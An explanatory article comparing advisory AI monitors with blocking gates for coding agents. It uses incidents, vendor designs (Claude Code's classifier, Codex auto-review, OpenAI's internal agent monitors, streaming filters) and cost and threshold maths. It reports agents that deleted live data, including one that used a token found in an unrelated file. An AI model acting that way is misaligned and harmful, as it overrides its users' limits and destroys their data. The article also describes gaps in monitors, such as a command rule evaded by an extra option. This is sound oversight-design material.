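# Advisory AI monitors and blocking gates in deployed oversight pipelines

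## What advisory monitors and blocking gates are

An automated monitor is a program that checks the actions of a person or another program for signs of a problem. An advisory monitor reports possible problems to a person, who decides what to do. A blocking gate stops an output or action unless it passes the check or someone overrides the gate. Hospitals have used both on drug orders for decades. Software companies now use them on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services.

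On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by using an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a block of storage at the cloud provider, Railway. The storage belonged to the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway later restored the data.

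Suppose a monitor between the agent and Railway had classified the command as destructive. As an advisory monitor, it would have warned the user that the command deletes storage used by the live database. A user watching the screen might have stopped the command in time, but one who was at lunch would have read the warning after the database was gone. As a blocking gate, the same monitor would have blocked the command and the database would have survived. The gate becomes a drawback when the user does want to delete an old test volume. An advisory message then takes only a glance to read, while the gate holds up legitimate work until someone approves the deletion or the agent finds another route.

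A written instruction to the agent is neither a monitor nor a gate. PocketOS's founder said the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared "code and action freeze". In both cases, nothing outside the model blocked the command. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do, but only the surrounding program's permission rules determine what it can do.

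### The parts of an oversight pipeline

An oversight pipeline consists of the monitored system, the monitor, a decision rule, a person and a log. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example, in which the monitored system is a coding agent that proposes one action at a time. The program allows many actions without sending them to the monitor, including file reads, which change nothing, and edits inside the project, which version control can undo.

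The monitor is a second language model that classifies the remaining actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to misclassify an action. It first gives each action a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

A decision rule determines what happens after the verdict. In auto mode, Claude Code returns a blocked command to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program brings in the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the process instead. Claude Code also logs recent denials, and the user can mark a logged action for another try. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, when the classifier returns no usable verdict, the program denies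 the action without adding it to the log.

Whether a check advises or blocks depends on the decision rule, and one monitor can do either. Claude Code's classifier can refuse to let the main agent hand a task to a helper agent, but it only attaches a warning when the helper returns its results. Because that warning goes to the main agent rather than a person, the classifier is not an advisory monitor in the full sense here. The rule also has to cover what happens when the monitor fails. Users can attach their own checks to Claude Code, and according to Anthropic's reference for these checks, the action usually goes ahead by default if a check crashes or times out. Users who want a failed check to block the action must set that option.

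### The range of designs

Between silent logging and outright refusal lie several intermediate designs. The table puts them in order of force.

| Design | What happens on a flag | Does the action wait? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The pipeline logs the verdict and shows it to nobody | No | Nobody acts on the verdict |
| Passive note | A message appears without interrupting the work | No | The user |
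| Soft stop | The user must acknowledge an alert but can dismiss it alone | Until the user responds | The user |
| Approval prompt | The action pauses for a yes or no | Yes | A person |
| Hard stop with third-party override | The action stops unless someone else clears it | Yes | The monitor, then the third party |
| Block with no override | The action does not run | It never runs | Whoever wrote the rule, in advance |

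OpenAI's automated code reviewer is advisory. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model that reads each proposed change to a codebase and comments on likely bugs. The change's author decides what to do about the comments.

The terms "soft stop" and "hard stop" come from hospital software. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe a soft stop as an alert that usually requires only acknowledgement. A hard stop prevents the order, or lets it continue only after a significant step such as a call to a pharmacist. Usage is looser elsewhere. A cost review, *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, counts an interruptive alert that the clinician must click on as a type of hard stop. Under Feldman and colleagues'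 description, that alert would be a soft stop if the click alone clears it. Results for "hard stops" are therefore hard to compare without knowing what clinicians had to do to get past them.

Approval prompts are the familiar form of blocking gate in coding agents. Claude Code's prompt shows the command and a short description of it, then lets the user allow it once, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, hand the decision to the automatic classifier, or refuse. The prompt can appear without a monitor having flagged anything. For example, a user can write a rule that triggers it before every command beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, even if the particular push is harmless.

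Claude Code's blocks also differ in whether users can override them. Users can clear some of the classifier's blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" is specific enough to permit a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" is not. Other classifier rules apply whatever the user asks. An organisation's administrators can also add prohibitions that take effect before the classifier sees the action, and developers cannot override these.

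The strictest design removes the option altogether. The review of hospital software costs found three studies in which hospitals took a test or order off the clinician's menu. Claude Code has an equivalent rule that hides a tool from the agent. Even a block with no override can miss cases. For example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" does not match the same push written with an extra option between "git" and "push".

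### Who decides and whether the action waits

Whether an action waits is a separate choice from whether a person or a machine decides on it. An approval prompt makes the action wait, as a gate does, but a person decides. A person also decides when the check only sends a passive note, but the action may be over before they read it.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can run commands freely. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, it has to ask, and the action waits for an answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a feature that has a second agent answer these requests instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same requests wait at the same boundary and only the reviewer changes.

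Users are interrupted far less often when a second agent replaces manual approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went outside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times, while having the second agent decide did so three times. A stronger intervention can therefore be less intrusive, though this seldom happens when a busy human has to deal with the block.

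A system can also delay an action without anyone judging whether it should go ahead. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway broadened a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. A delay like this gives a person time to act on a warning that would otherwise come too late.

In Codex, the reviewing agent makes the final decision on overrides. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The agent considers that approval, but can still refuse if its policy doesn't allow users to authorize that class of action.

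For many users, the classifier already decides on routine actions that a person used to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the classifier would replace routine approval prompts in new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, a description that fits the PocketOS case fairly well.

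### Measuring a monitor

Four metrics describe how well a monitor separates bad cases from harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, an agent issues 10,000 commands, 100 of which would do damage the user never agreed to.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad commands | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless commands | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All commands | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases that are bad before any check (here 100 of 10,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The remaining 20% is the miss rate, or false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad (80 of 278, or about 29%).

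Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, and they can look very different for the same monitor. A false positive rate of 2% sounds excellent, yet seven flags in ten are false alarms, because harmless commands are so much more numerous. The relation is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 10 of the 10,000 commands are bad, the same monitor flags 8 of them along with about 200 harmless ones. Its precision drops to about 4%, or one real problem in every 26 flags. A monitor that did well on a test set full of bad cases can therefore be a nuisance in ordinary use, where bad cases are rarer.

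A stricter monitor catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms, so designers weigh the harm from missed cases against the harm from false alarms, using a calculation the next section explains. OpenAI accepts somewhat lower recall in its code reviewer for higher precision, reasoning that people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

All of these figures depend on someone's judgement of what counts as bad. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. Whether that was harmful depends on whether the user meant those branches or only the copies on their own machine. Recall is also hard to measure because missed cases aren't flagged. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overreaching actions to test its classifier on, compared with 10,000 samples of ordinary traffic.

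The people who receive the flags can also fail. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many that were irrelevant or harmless. The US health agency AHRQ explains that it leads clinicians to ignore critical warnings along with meaningless ones. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer with this bias approves a bad command because the monitor didn't flag it. Complacency is checking less than the task needs because one assumes the automation works, and may mean not opening the file at all.

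### Hospital alerts as evidence

Software that checks drug orders as clinicians enter them has a much longer record than any monitor of AI agents. Hospitals have tried both advice and blocking on the same sort of decision, and researchers have run randomized trials, which can separate the effect of an alert from other changes on the ward. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomized evidence only for alerts that interrupt the clinician. Every study of passive alerts in the review reported positive results, but none was randomized, so the evidence for passive alerts is weaker than those results suggest. The review also notes that one alert close to a hard stop delayed treatment for some patients.

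The comparison with AI agents is weak in several ways. A hospital alert goes to the clinician who wrote the order, who knows the patient and can often tell at once whether the alert is right. The user of a coding agent is judging a command that a machine wrote, and may not understand it. Agents also act faster and in greater volume. A clinician can pause over an order, but the PocketOS agent completed the entire deletion in nine seconds, and a single agent can propose more actions in an afternoon than anyone would want to read.

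An agent can also respond to a denial by trying something else. By OpenAI's count, the reviewing agent denied 7 of the 720 requests, and in 4 of those cases Codex continued by a safer route without involving the user. A mistaken block may therefore require only one retry from an agent, whereas a mistaken block on a drug order can delay a patient's treatment. But an agent may also keep pursuing an action that the gate has refused, so Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews.

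## Setting the threshold: the costs of misses, false alarms and human checks

When a monitor flags an action, the pipeline can let the action run anyway, stop it, or ask a person. Each choice has an expected loss, which is its average cost over many similar flags. Which loss is lowest depends on six quantities:

- p is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged actions that are bad.
- L is the loss when a bad action runs.
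- F is the cost of stopping a good action, such as the delay while the agent finds another route.
- V is the cost of a human check, mostly the person's time.
- h is the chance that the person stops a flagged action that is bad.
- q is the chance that the person stops a flagged action that is good.

The expected losses per flag are:

allowing = pL

blocking = (1 − p)F

advising = V + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)qF

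Allowing a flagged action does harm only if the flag was right, which has probability p, and blocking it does harm only if the flag was wrong, which has probability 1 − p. With advising, a person spends V checking each flag, right or wrong. They also let some bad actions through, at a loss of L each, and stop some good ones, at a loss of F each.

The formulas assume that stopping a bad action causes no losses and that the person responds before the action does damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so h would have been zero for a warning sent to a user who was away.

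Advising is worthwhile only if the person can tell good flagged actions from bad ones. Suppose they can't, and they stop a fixed share x of everything the monitor flags. Then h and q both equal x, and the cost of advising becomes V + (1 − x)pL + x(1 − p)F. This is V plus a weighted average of the costs of allowing and blocking, so it always exceeds the lower of those two costs. The person has to contribute something the monitor lacks, such as knowing which branches they meant when they asked the agent to "clean up old branches".

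### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 9 of the dangerous actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 109 in all, so its precision is about 8%.

Let one unit be ten minutes of a developer's time. A wrongful block wastes one unit (F = 1), a check takes five minutes (V = 0.5), and a dangerous action takes a little over eight hours to repair (L = 50). Allowing a flagged action then loses 4.1 units on average, while blocking it loses 0.92.

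If the person stops 20% of the bad actions and none of the good ones (h = 0.2, q = 0), advising costs 3.8 units: 0.5 for the check and 3.3 for the bad actions that still run. Blocking costs about a quarter as much, even though 92% of the blocks are mistakes. For advising to match blocking, the person would have to stop about 90% of the bad actions the monitor flags.

The answer changes if a wrongful block costs 10 units, perhaps because it delays a release that several people are waiting for. Blocking then costs 9.2 units per flag. Advising still costs 3.8 and becomes the cheapest choice, though it is only slightly better than ignoring the monitor. If h fell below about 12%, the time spent on checks would be worth more than the damage they prevented.

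### How the base rate changes the choice

The next table uses the same monitor and costs but varies the number of dangerous actions. The last four columns give the expected loss per flag, with q = 0.

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Flags | Precision | Allow | Advise (h = 0.2) | Block (F = 1) | Block (F = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.9% | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 109 | 8% | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
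| 100 | 189 | 48% | 24 | 20 | 0.52 | 5.2 |

With one dangerous action in 10,000, allowing gives the lowest average loss at either value of F. Even a perfect reviewer would increase the loss, because each check adds 0.5 and prevents an average of only 0.45. The monitor might still be useful in shadow mode. With 100 dangerous actions in 10,000, blocking gives the lowest average loss at both values of F. A reviewer would have to stop 99.9% of the dangerous flagged actions to match blocking at F = 1, and 80% at F = 10.

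The same difficulty affects collision warnings in cars. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the detector is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

The costs in the table exclude actions that the monitor never flags. The monitor misses one of the 10 dangerous actions, which costs 50 units under every design. Over all 10,000 actions, having no monitor costs 500 units. Blocking at F = 1 reduces this to about 150, with 100 from wrongful blocks and 50 from the miss. Advising at h = 0.2 reduces it only to about 464. A perfect reviewer would lower that to about 104, but could not stop the missed action because the monitor never flagged it.

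### Where to put the threshold

Many monitors produce a score and raise a flag when it reaches a threshold. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from noisy evidence, gives the best threshold for a detector working alone.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, state the threshold as a likelihood ratio: how many times more often bad cases produce evidence of a given strength than harmless cases do. For a gate, with b as the base rate, their formula becomes:

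threshold = ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (F ÷ L)

In the worked example, b is 0.001 and the threshold is about 20, so the gate should block an action only if the evidence is at least 20 times as likely to appear when an action is dangerous as when it is harmless. If F rises from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to about 200. If dangerous actions become ten times as common while F stays at 1, the threshold falls to about 2.

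An equivalent rule is to block any action whose probability of being bad exceeds F ÷ (F + L), which is about 2% when F = 1 and 17% when F = 10. This cutoff applies to each flag separately. A monitor with a precision of 8% may raise some flags that have a 40% chance of being right and others that have a 1% chance. At F = 1, it should block the actions with a 40% chance of being bad and allow those with a 1% chance, even though blocking everything it flags is still better than blocking nothing.

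A score also lets the pipeline use more than one response. With F = 10, h = 0.2 and q = 0, allowing an action has the lowest expected cost when the probability that it is bad is below 5%, advising does between 5% and 19%, and blocking does above that. If the person is better at spotting bad actions (h = 0.9), the range for advising widens to between about 1% and 63%. With F = 1 and h = 0.2, advising never has the lowest expected cost. The right threshold for an advisory monitor therefore depends on who receives the flags as well as on the monitor.

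### Why the person's response depends on the monitor

So far h has been fixed, but it can change with the threshold. With a low threshold, the reviewer gets more flags, and more of them are false. In the worked example, 109 checks of five minutes each would take about nine hours. If the agent produced its 10,000 actions in a day, one reviewer could not do all the checks properly.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for settings such as power plants and aircraft cockpits. They modelled the automated monitor and the human operator as two detectors in series, with noisy and partly overlapping information about the same process. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and operator together, and that adjusting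 it to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

The person may also add less than expected. Meyer and Kuchar measure a detector by its sensitivity, the distance between its average readings for bad and harmless cases, in standard deviations. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. But a person with a sensitivity of 1 can, at best, raise a monitor's sensitivity from 2 to only about 2.06. These figures assume that the two have independent information and that the person gives the monitor's output exactly the right weight.

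In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give valid aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. Adding a person to a much better monitor can therefore worsen detection, because the person overrides correct flags. Meyer and Kuchar caution that an aid may have other benefits, such as keeping the person aware of what is going on.

#### When most alarms are false

People respond less to alarms that are often false, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

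In the worked example, a person who did the same without checking would stop about 8% of flagged actions, whether good or bad. Advising would then cost about 4.4 units per flag, more than the 4.1 units for ignoring the monitor.

Being able to check an alarm makes a large difference. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants, who inspected the output of a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. In every condition, the alarm flagged 80% of faulty products and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied its precision from 10% to 90% by changing only the share of products that were faulty.

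In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. At 10% precision they responded to about 16% of alarms by the second block of trials, while at 70% and above they responded to almost all. In the second experiment, participants could look up accurate data on the product, which took about eight seconds. They checked most alarms even at 10% precision, and 98% of their decisions after an alarm were correct. Nearly doubling the checking time made little difference.

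But the checks took time from other work. Across the three conditions with a precision of 50% or less, participants completed about 19% fewer orders in a parallel task than participants in the first experiment did. When Manzey and colleagues added another task in the last experiment, people again ignored most alarms at 10% precision. A low-precision advisory monitor may therefore work well for someone who has time and good data, but fail when the same person gets busy. A developer's check is also harder than the one in the experiment, where the data always showed whether an alarm was correct.

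For alarms that people cannot check, Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from the operator. If precision exceeds 50%, operators will comply with most alarms anyway, so designers may as well automate the response. If precision is lower but a miss would be disastrous, operators should have binding orders to act on every alarm. Commercial pilots already have such orders for their aircraft's collision avoidance system. The alarm then works much like a gate, with the pilot carrying out the response.

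#### False alarms compared with misses

Researchers have also compared aids that raise too many alarms with aids that miss too much. They distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (doing other work while the alarm is silent). One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how false alarms and misses affect people's use of an automated aid. In their study, 32 students kept a moving target centred on a screen while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid and some had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was wrong on 40% of trials, and its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other. The false-alarm group took an average of 1.9 seconds to respond to a failure, compared with 0.9 seconds for the miss group and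 0.8 seconds for students with no aid. The false-alarm group also kept looking at the gauge when the alarm was silent, so false alarms reduced both compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting its silence).

The experiment also shows why q matters. The false-alarm group agreed with 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones. In the worked example with F = 10, a reviewer with those rates would cost 4.0 units per flag, slightly more than the reviewer who stops only 20% of bad actions but never stops a good one. At 8% precision, harmless flags are so numerous that stopping a third of them cancels out the benefit of catching nearly every bad one. (The students' aid had a precision of 56%, so their rates might well be different at 8%.)

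Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, got a contrary result. Student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots had an alert that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve had one that made four false alarms for every miss. The second group was much better at identifying real conflicts (a sensitivity of 3.4 versus 1.9) and also tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement.

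The two results may be compatible. The alert that helped the pilots had a precision of about 70% and flagged 40% of harmless cases, whereas the aid that hurt the students flagged 80% of them. A moderate bias towards false alarms may help when misses are serious, but an extreme one does damage. About half of the cases in both experiments were real problems, so we can learn little from either about a monitor looking for one dangerous action in a thousand. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to rare events, where precision may fall far below 50%.

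A better monitor can also lower h in the long run, because people lose practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example in which an organisation with a very good checker stops paying for practice. When that checker first fails, the organisation's staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at an organisation with a weaker checker.

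### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's advisory code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company by October 2025. In their December 2025 account of it, Trębacz and colleagues write that they want findings that maximise:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) corresponds to p, and C(human verification) to V. C(saved) is the cost a correct comment saves, and C(false alarm) is the damage a wrong one does. Posting no comment scores zero, so a comment is worth posting only if its total score is positive.

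The confidence needed to post a comment depends heavily on the bug. Suppose verification costs 0.5 units and a false alarm costs 1. A comment that would save 2 units is worth posting only if it has at least a 50% chance of being correct, while one that would save 50 units needs only about a 3% chance. Some correct comments are not worth posting. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of one that points out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

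The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These percentages don't measure the reviewer's precision, because authors may ignore correct comments or act on mistaken ones. In the notation above, the share of comments that lead to a change is ph + (1 − p)q. If authors never acted on mistaken comments, h and the precision p would both have to be at least 46%, whereas the precision in the worked example is only 8%.

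The lower figure for agent-written code could mean the comments were less accurate or that authors paid them less attention. The 36% doesn't measure recall either, because nobody knows how many of the other changes contained bugs.

Part of the reviewer's precision comes from better information. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole codebase and letting it run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, whereas moving a threshold reduces either misses or false alarms at the expense of the other. OpenAI then trained a version for review. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* reports that experienced engineers rated this version's comments on open-source code for correctness and importance.

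#### When lower recall is a mistake

OpenAI's reason for accepting lower recall is that people bypass a noisy tool. This fits the formulas when h is sensitive to false alarms. If a monitor has 90% recall but the person stops only 20% of the bad actions it flags (h = 20%), together they stop 18% of all bad actions. With a monitor that has 60% recall, they stop 36% if its greater precision raises h to 60%.

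The reasoning is weaker when no person has to read the flags. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts that the checks will be over-sensitive. These false alarms don't take up developers' time or reduce their trust. A blocking gate also needs no human check on each flag, so it can tolerate low precision if wrongful blocks do little harm, as in the example with F = 1. But users may switch off a gate that often gets in their way, which reduces its recall to zero.

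Lower recall is also harder to justify when nothing else will catch the mistake. If the code reviewer misses a bug, a test or a developer may still catch it later. But a command that deletes a live database and its backups can't be undone. For a loss that large, even a 3% chance that the monitor is right may justify an interruption.

The missed cases may also be the ones that people and other checks are least likely to find. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues have not measured this directly, but they compare how often the reviewer finds useful problems in agent-written and human-written code, and so far it has been similarly effective on both. They also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, which would make each miss more harmful.

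OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance between misses and false alarms through written instructions for all or part of a codebase. The instructions it tested ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. A team could ask for more findings on its backup code than on a research notebook.

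## How quickly a check must answer

The formulas in the last section assume that a person who gets a warning can act before the damage is done. Whether this is true depends largely on when the check runs. A pipeline can check an action before it happens, while it happens, piece by piece as output appears, or after the session has ended. Later checks delay the user less, but they can prevent less of the damage.

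| When the check runs | Harm it can still prevent | What the user waits for | What a late alarm leaves to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | All harm from the actions it stops | The check, plus a person's answer if the pipeline asks for one | Nothing |
| In parallel with the action | Harm that takes longer than the alarm and the response, and harm from later actions | Nothing, unless there is an alarm | The action and any work that built on it |
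| While output streams | Harm from text the user has not yet seen | A short pause before each piece, or nothing if text appears unchecked | Text already shown, copied or passed to another program |
| After the session | Slow harm, and repeats of the same problem | Nothing | Potentially everything the agent did |

Claude Code's classifier runs before the action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that runs in parallel with a model working on long tasks. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The action that set off the alarm may already have run, so the pause mainly protects against later actions.

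A later check also has more evidence. A check that runs before an action can't take account of the result, and steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user ruled out. OpenAI's monitor therefore reviews the whole sequence of actions. A pipeline may need an early check for irreversible actions and a later one for problems that emerge over many steps.

### The time-to-harm rule

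A check that doesn't hold up the action can prevent harm only if:

monitor time + human response time < time to irreversible harm

Monitor time runs from the start of the action to the alarm. Human response time runs from the alarm until the person's decision takes effect, so it includes noticing the message, understanding it and stopping the program. If the alarm triggers an automatic stop, the only delay after the alarm is the time the stop takes to work.

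If a parallel monitor had needed three seconds to raise a warning about the nine-second PocketOS deletion, the user would have had six seconds to read and understand it and stop the agent. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions extends the deadline, so the monitor could take half an hour and the user could leave the warning until the next morning.

Response times vary, so designers should plan for slow responses as well as typical ones. Someone who usually answers within a minute may be asleep for eight hours. The last section defined h as the chance that the person stops a bad flagged action. It equals the chance that they respond in time multiplied by the chance that they then make the right decision. If a reviewer reaches only half of bad actions in time and judges 80% of those correctly, h is 40%, and perfect judgement would raise it only to 50%.

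Whether an action can be undone depends partly on preparation. Version control can keep a bad edit reversible for months, but nobody can reliably recall a sent email. Advice to a clinician, such as that given by the AI safety net in Kenyan clinics described in the next section, is most useful before the patient leaves. Some harm builds up gradually. If an agent spends an hour copying customer records to the wrong place, an alarm after ten minutes comes too late for some customers but still protects the rest.

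### How the waiting adds up

A gate meets the time-to-harm rule automatically, but it makes the user wait. Suppose a coding agent takes 400 actions in a session at about ten seconds each, or 67 minutes in all. A three-second check on every action adds 20 minutes, which makes the session 30% longer.

The pipeline could instead check only the risky actions. In OpenAI's illustrative count, 7.2% of Codex's actions went outside the sandbox. Checking the same share here would mean 29 checks and about a minute and a half of waiting.

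Selective checking is better only if it doesn't miss too many dangerous actions. The next table uses the last section's figures: one action in 1,000 is dangerous and takes 500 minutes to repair, a wrongful block wastes 10 minutes, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. A further assumption is that 95% of dangerous actions fall in the group that gets checked.

| Average per session | Check every action | Check risky actions only |
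|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 400 | 29 |
| Time spent waiting | 20 min | 1.5 min |
| Time lost to wrongful blocks | 40 min | 3 min |
| Repair work prevented | 180 min | 171 min |
| Net saving | 120 min | 167 min |

Selective checking prevents 9 minutes less repair work than checking everything, but it saves about 55 minutes of waiting and wrongful blocks. It saves more time overall as long as the risky group contains at least about 70% of the dangerous actions. If each dangerous action took ten times as long to repair, checking everything would save slightly more time, because repairing the few dangerous actions outside the risky group would take longer than the extra waiting and wrongful blocks.

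The table counts every second of waiting as lost work, which overstates the loss if the developer does something else while waiting. Approval prompts cause less predictable delays. An automated check might take three seconds each time, but an unanswered prompt can hold up the agent until the user returns. A two-stage classifier like Claude Code's shortens the average wait for automated checks.

### Filters on streaming text

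Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter has to hold text back or risk flagging it after the user has seen it. The large cloud platforms let their customers choose between the two.

By default, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the company's cloud platform, Azure, collects text in a buffer, runs the filter on it, and then releases or blocks that chunk. Customers can switch to an asynchronous mode, in which text appears at once while the filter works in the background. The stream stops if the filter finds a violation, but Microsoft guarantees only that the filter will flag it within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

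A thousand characters is roughly 170 English words, enough for a complete set of dangerous instructions. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of a famous song. The answer starts to appear, and the stream stops only when the filter flags a 991-character stretch as protected material. The customer's application is responsible for removing text already on the screen.

Amazon's Bedrock platform offers the same choice and also buffers by default. According to Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, users in asynchronous mode may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes and Bedrock blocks later chunks. Bedrock also can't mask sensitive information in this mode, presumably because masking has to happen before the text goes out.

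With buffering, how long each wait lasts depends partly on chunk size. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters between checks, so an answer of 1,000 characters needs about 20 checks. With an interval of 500 characters, it would need only two, but the user would wait longer for each piece of text.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. The choice also depends on how the output is used. An application can remove text from a screen, but a user may already have copied it. If another program runs the output as a command, the command may finish before the verdict arrives.

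Developers may also change the mode without thinking much about safety. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit for building AI applications, covers text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. It lists the asynchronous filter as a solution some users have reported. A developer who follows this advice to fix the display also changes what users can see before a verdict.

Both platforms can also report problems without blocking anything. Microsoft calls this "annotate mode" for its optional filters. According to a reply on Microsoft's support forum, customers need approval to make the default filter annotate without blocking. Bedrock's equivalent is "detect mode", which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using to look for mistakes before a filter goes live. For example, a high-strength filter blocks even content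 that it classifies as harmful with low confidence, and developers can use detect mode to see how often that would happen.

An application that only logs these reports runs the filter in shadow mode, while one that shows them to a person uses it as an advisory monitor.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents was at first advisory and worked after the fact. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described a language model that reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, graded any problem by severity and alerted staff to suspicious cases. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. No real session reached the highest severity level.

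A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. The developers using the agents never had to wait for a check. But it is hard to judge the monitor's accuracy from these counts. Many alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the number of real problems is unclear. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure the miss rate with confidence.

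The 30 minutes start when the session ends. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, the alert could arrive eight and a half hours later. A monitor like this can find a recurring problem before it affects thousands more sessions, but it can't stop a nine-second deletion. OpenAI used the monitor's findings to update its safeguards. It also wanted to shorten the delay, which could eventually allow checks before actions take place.

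By August, OpenAI had a faster monitoring system for the training and testing of its most capable models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text the model generates) and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing, instead of waiting for the session to end.

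The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, the activity could continue for an hour. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output.

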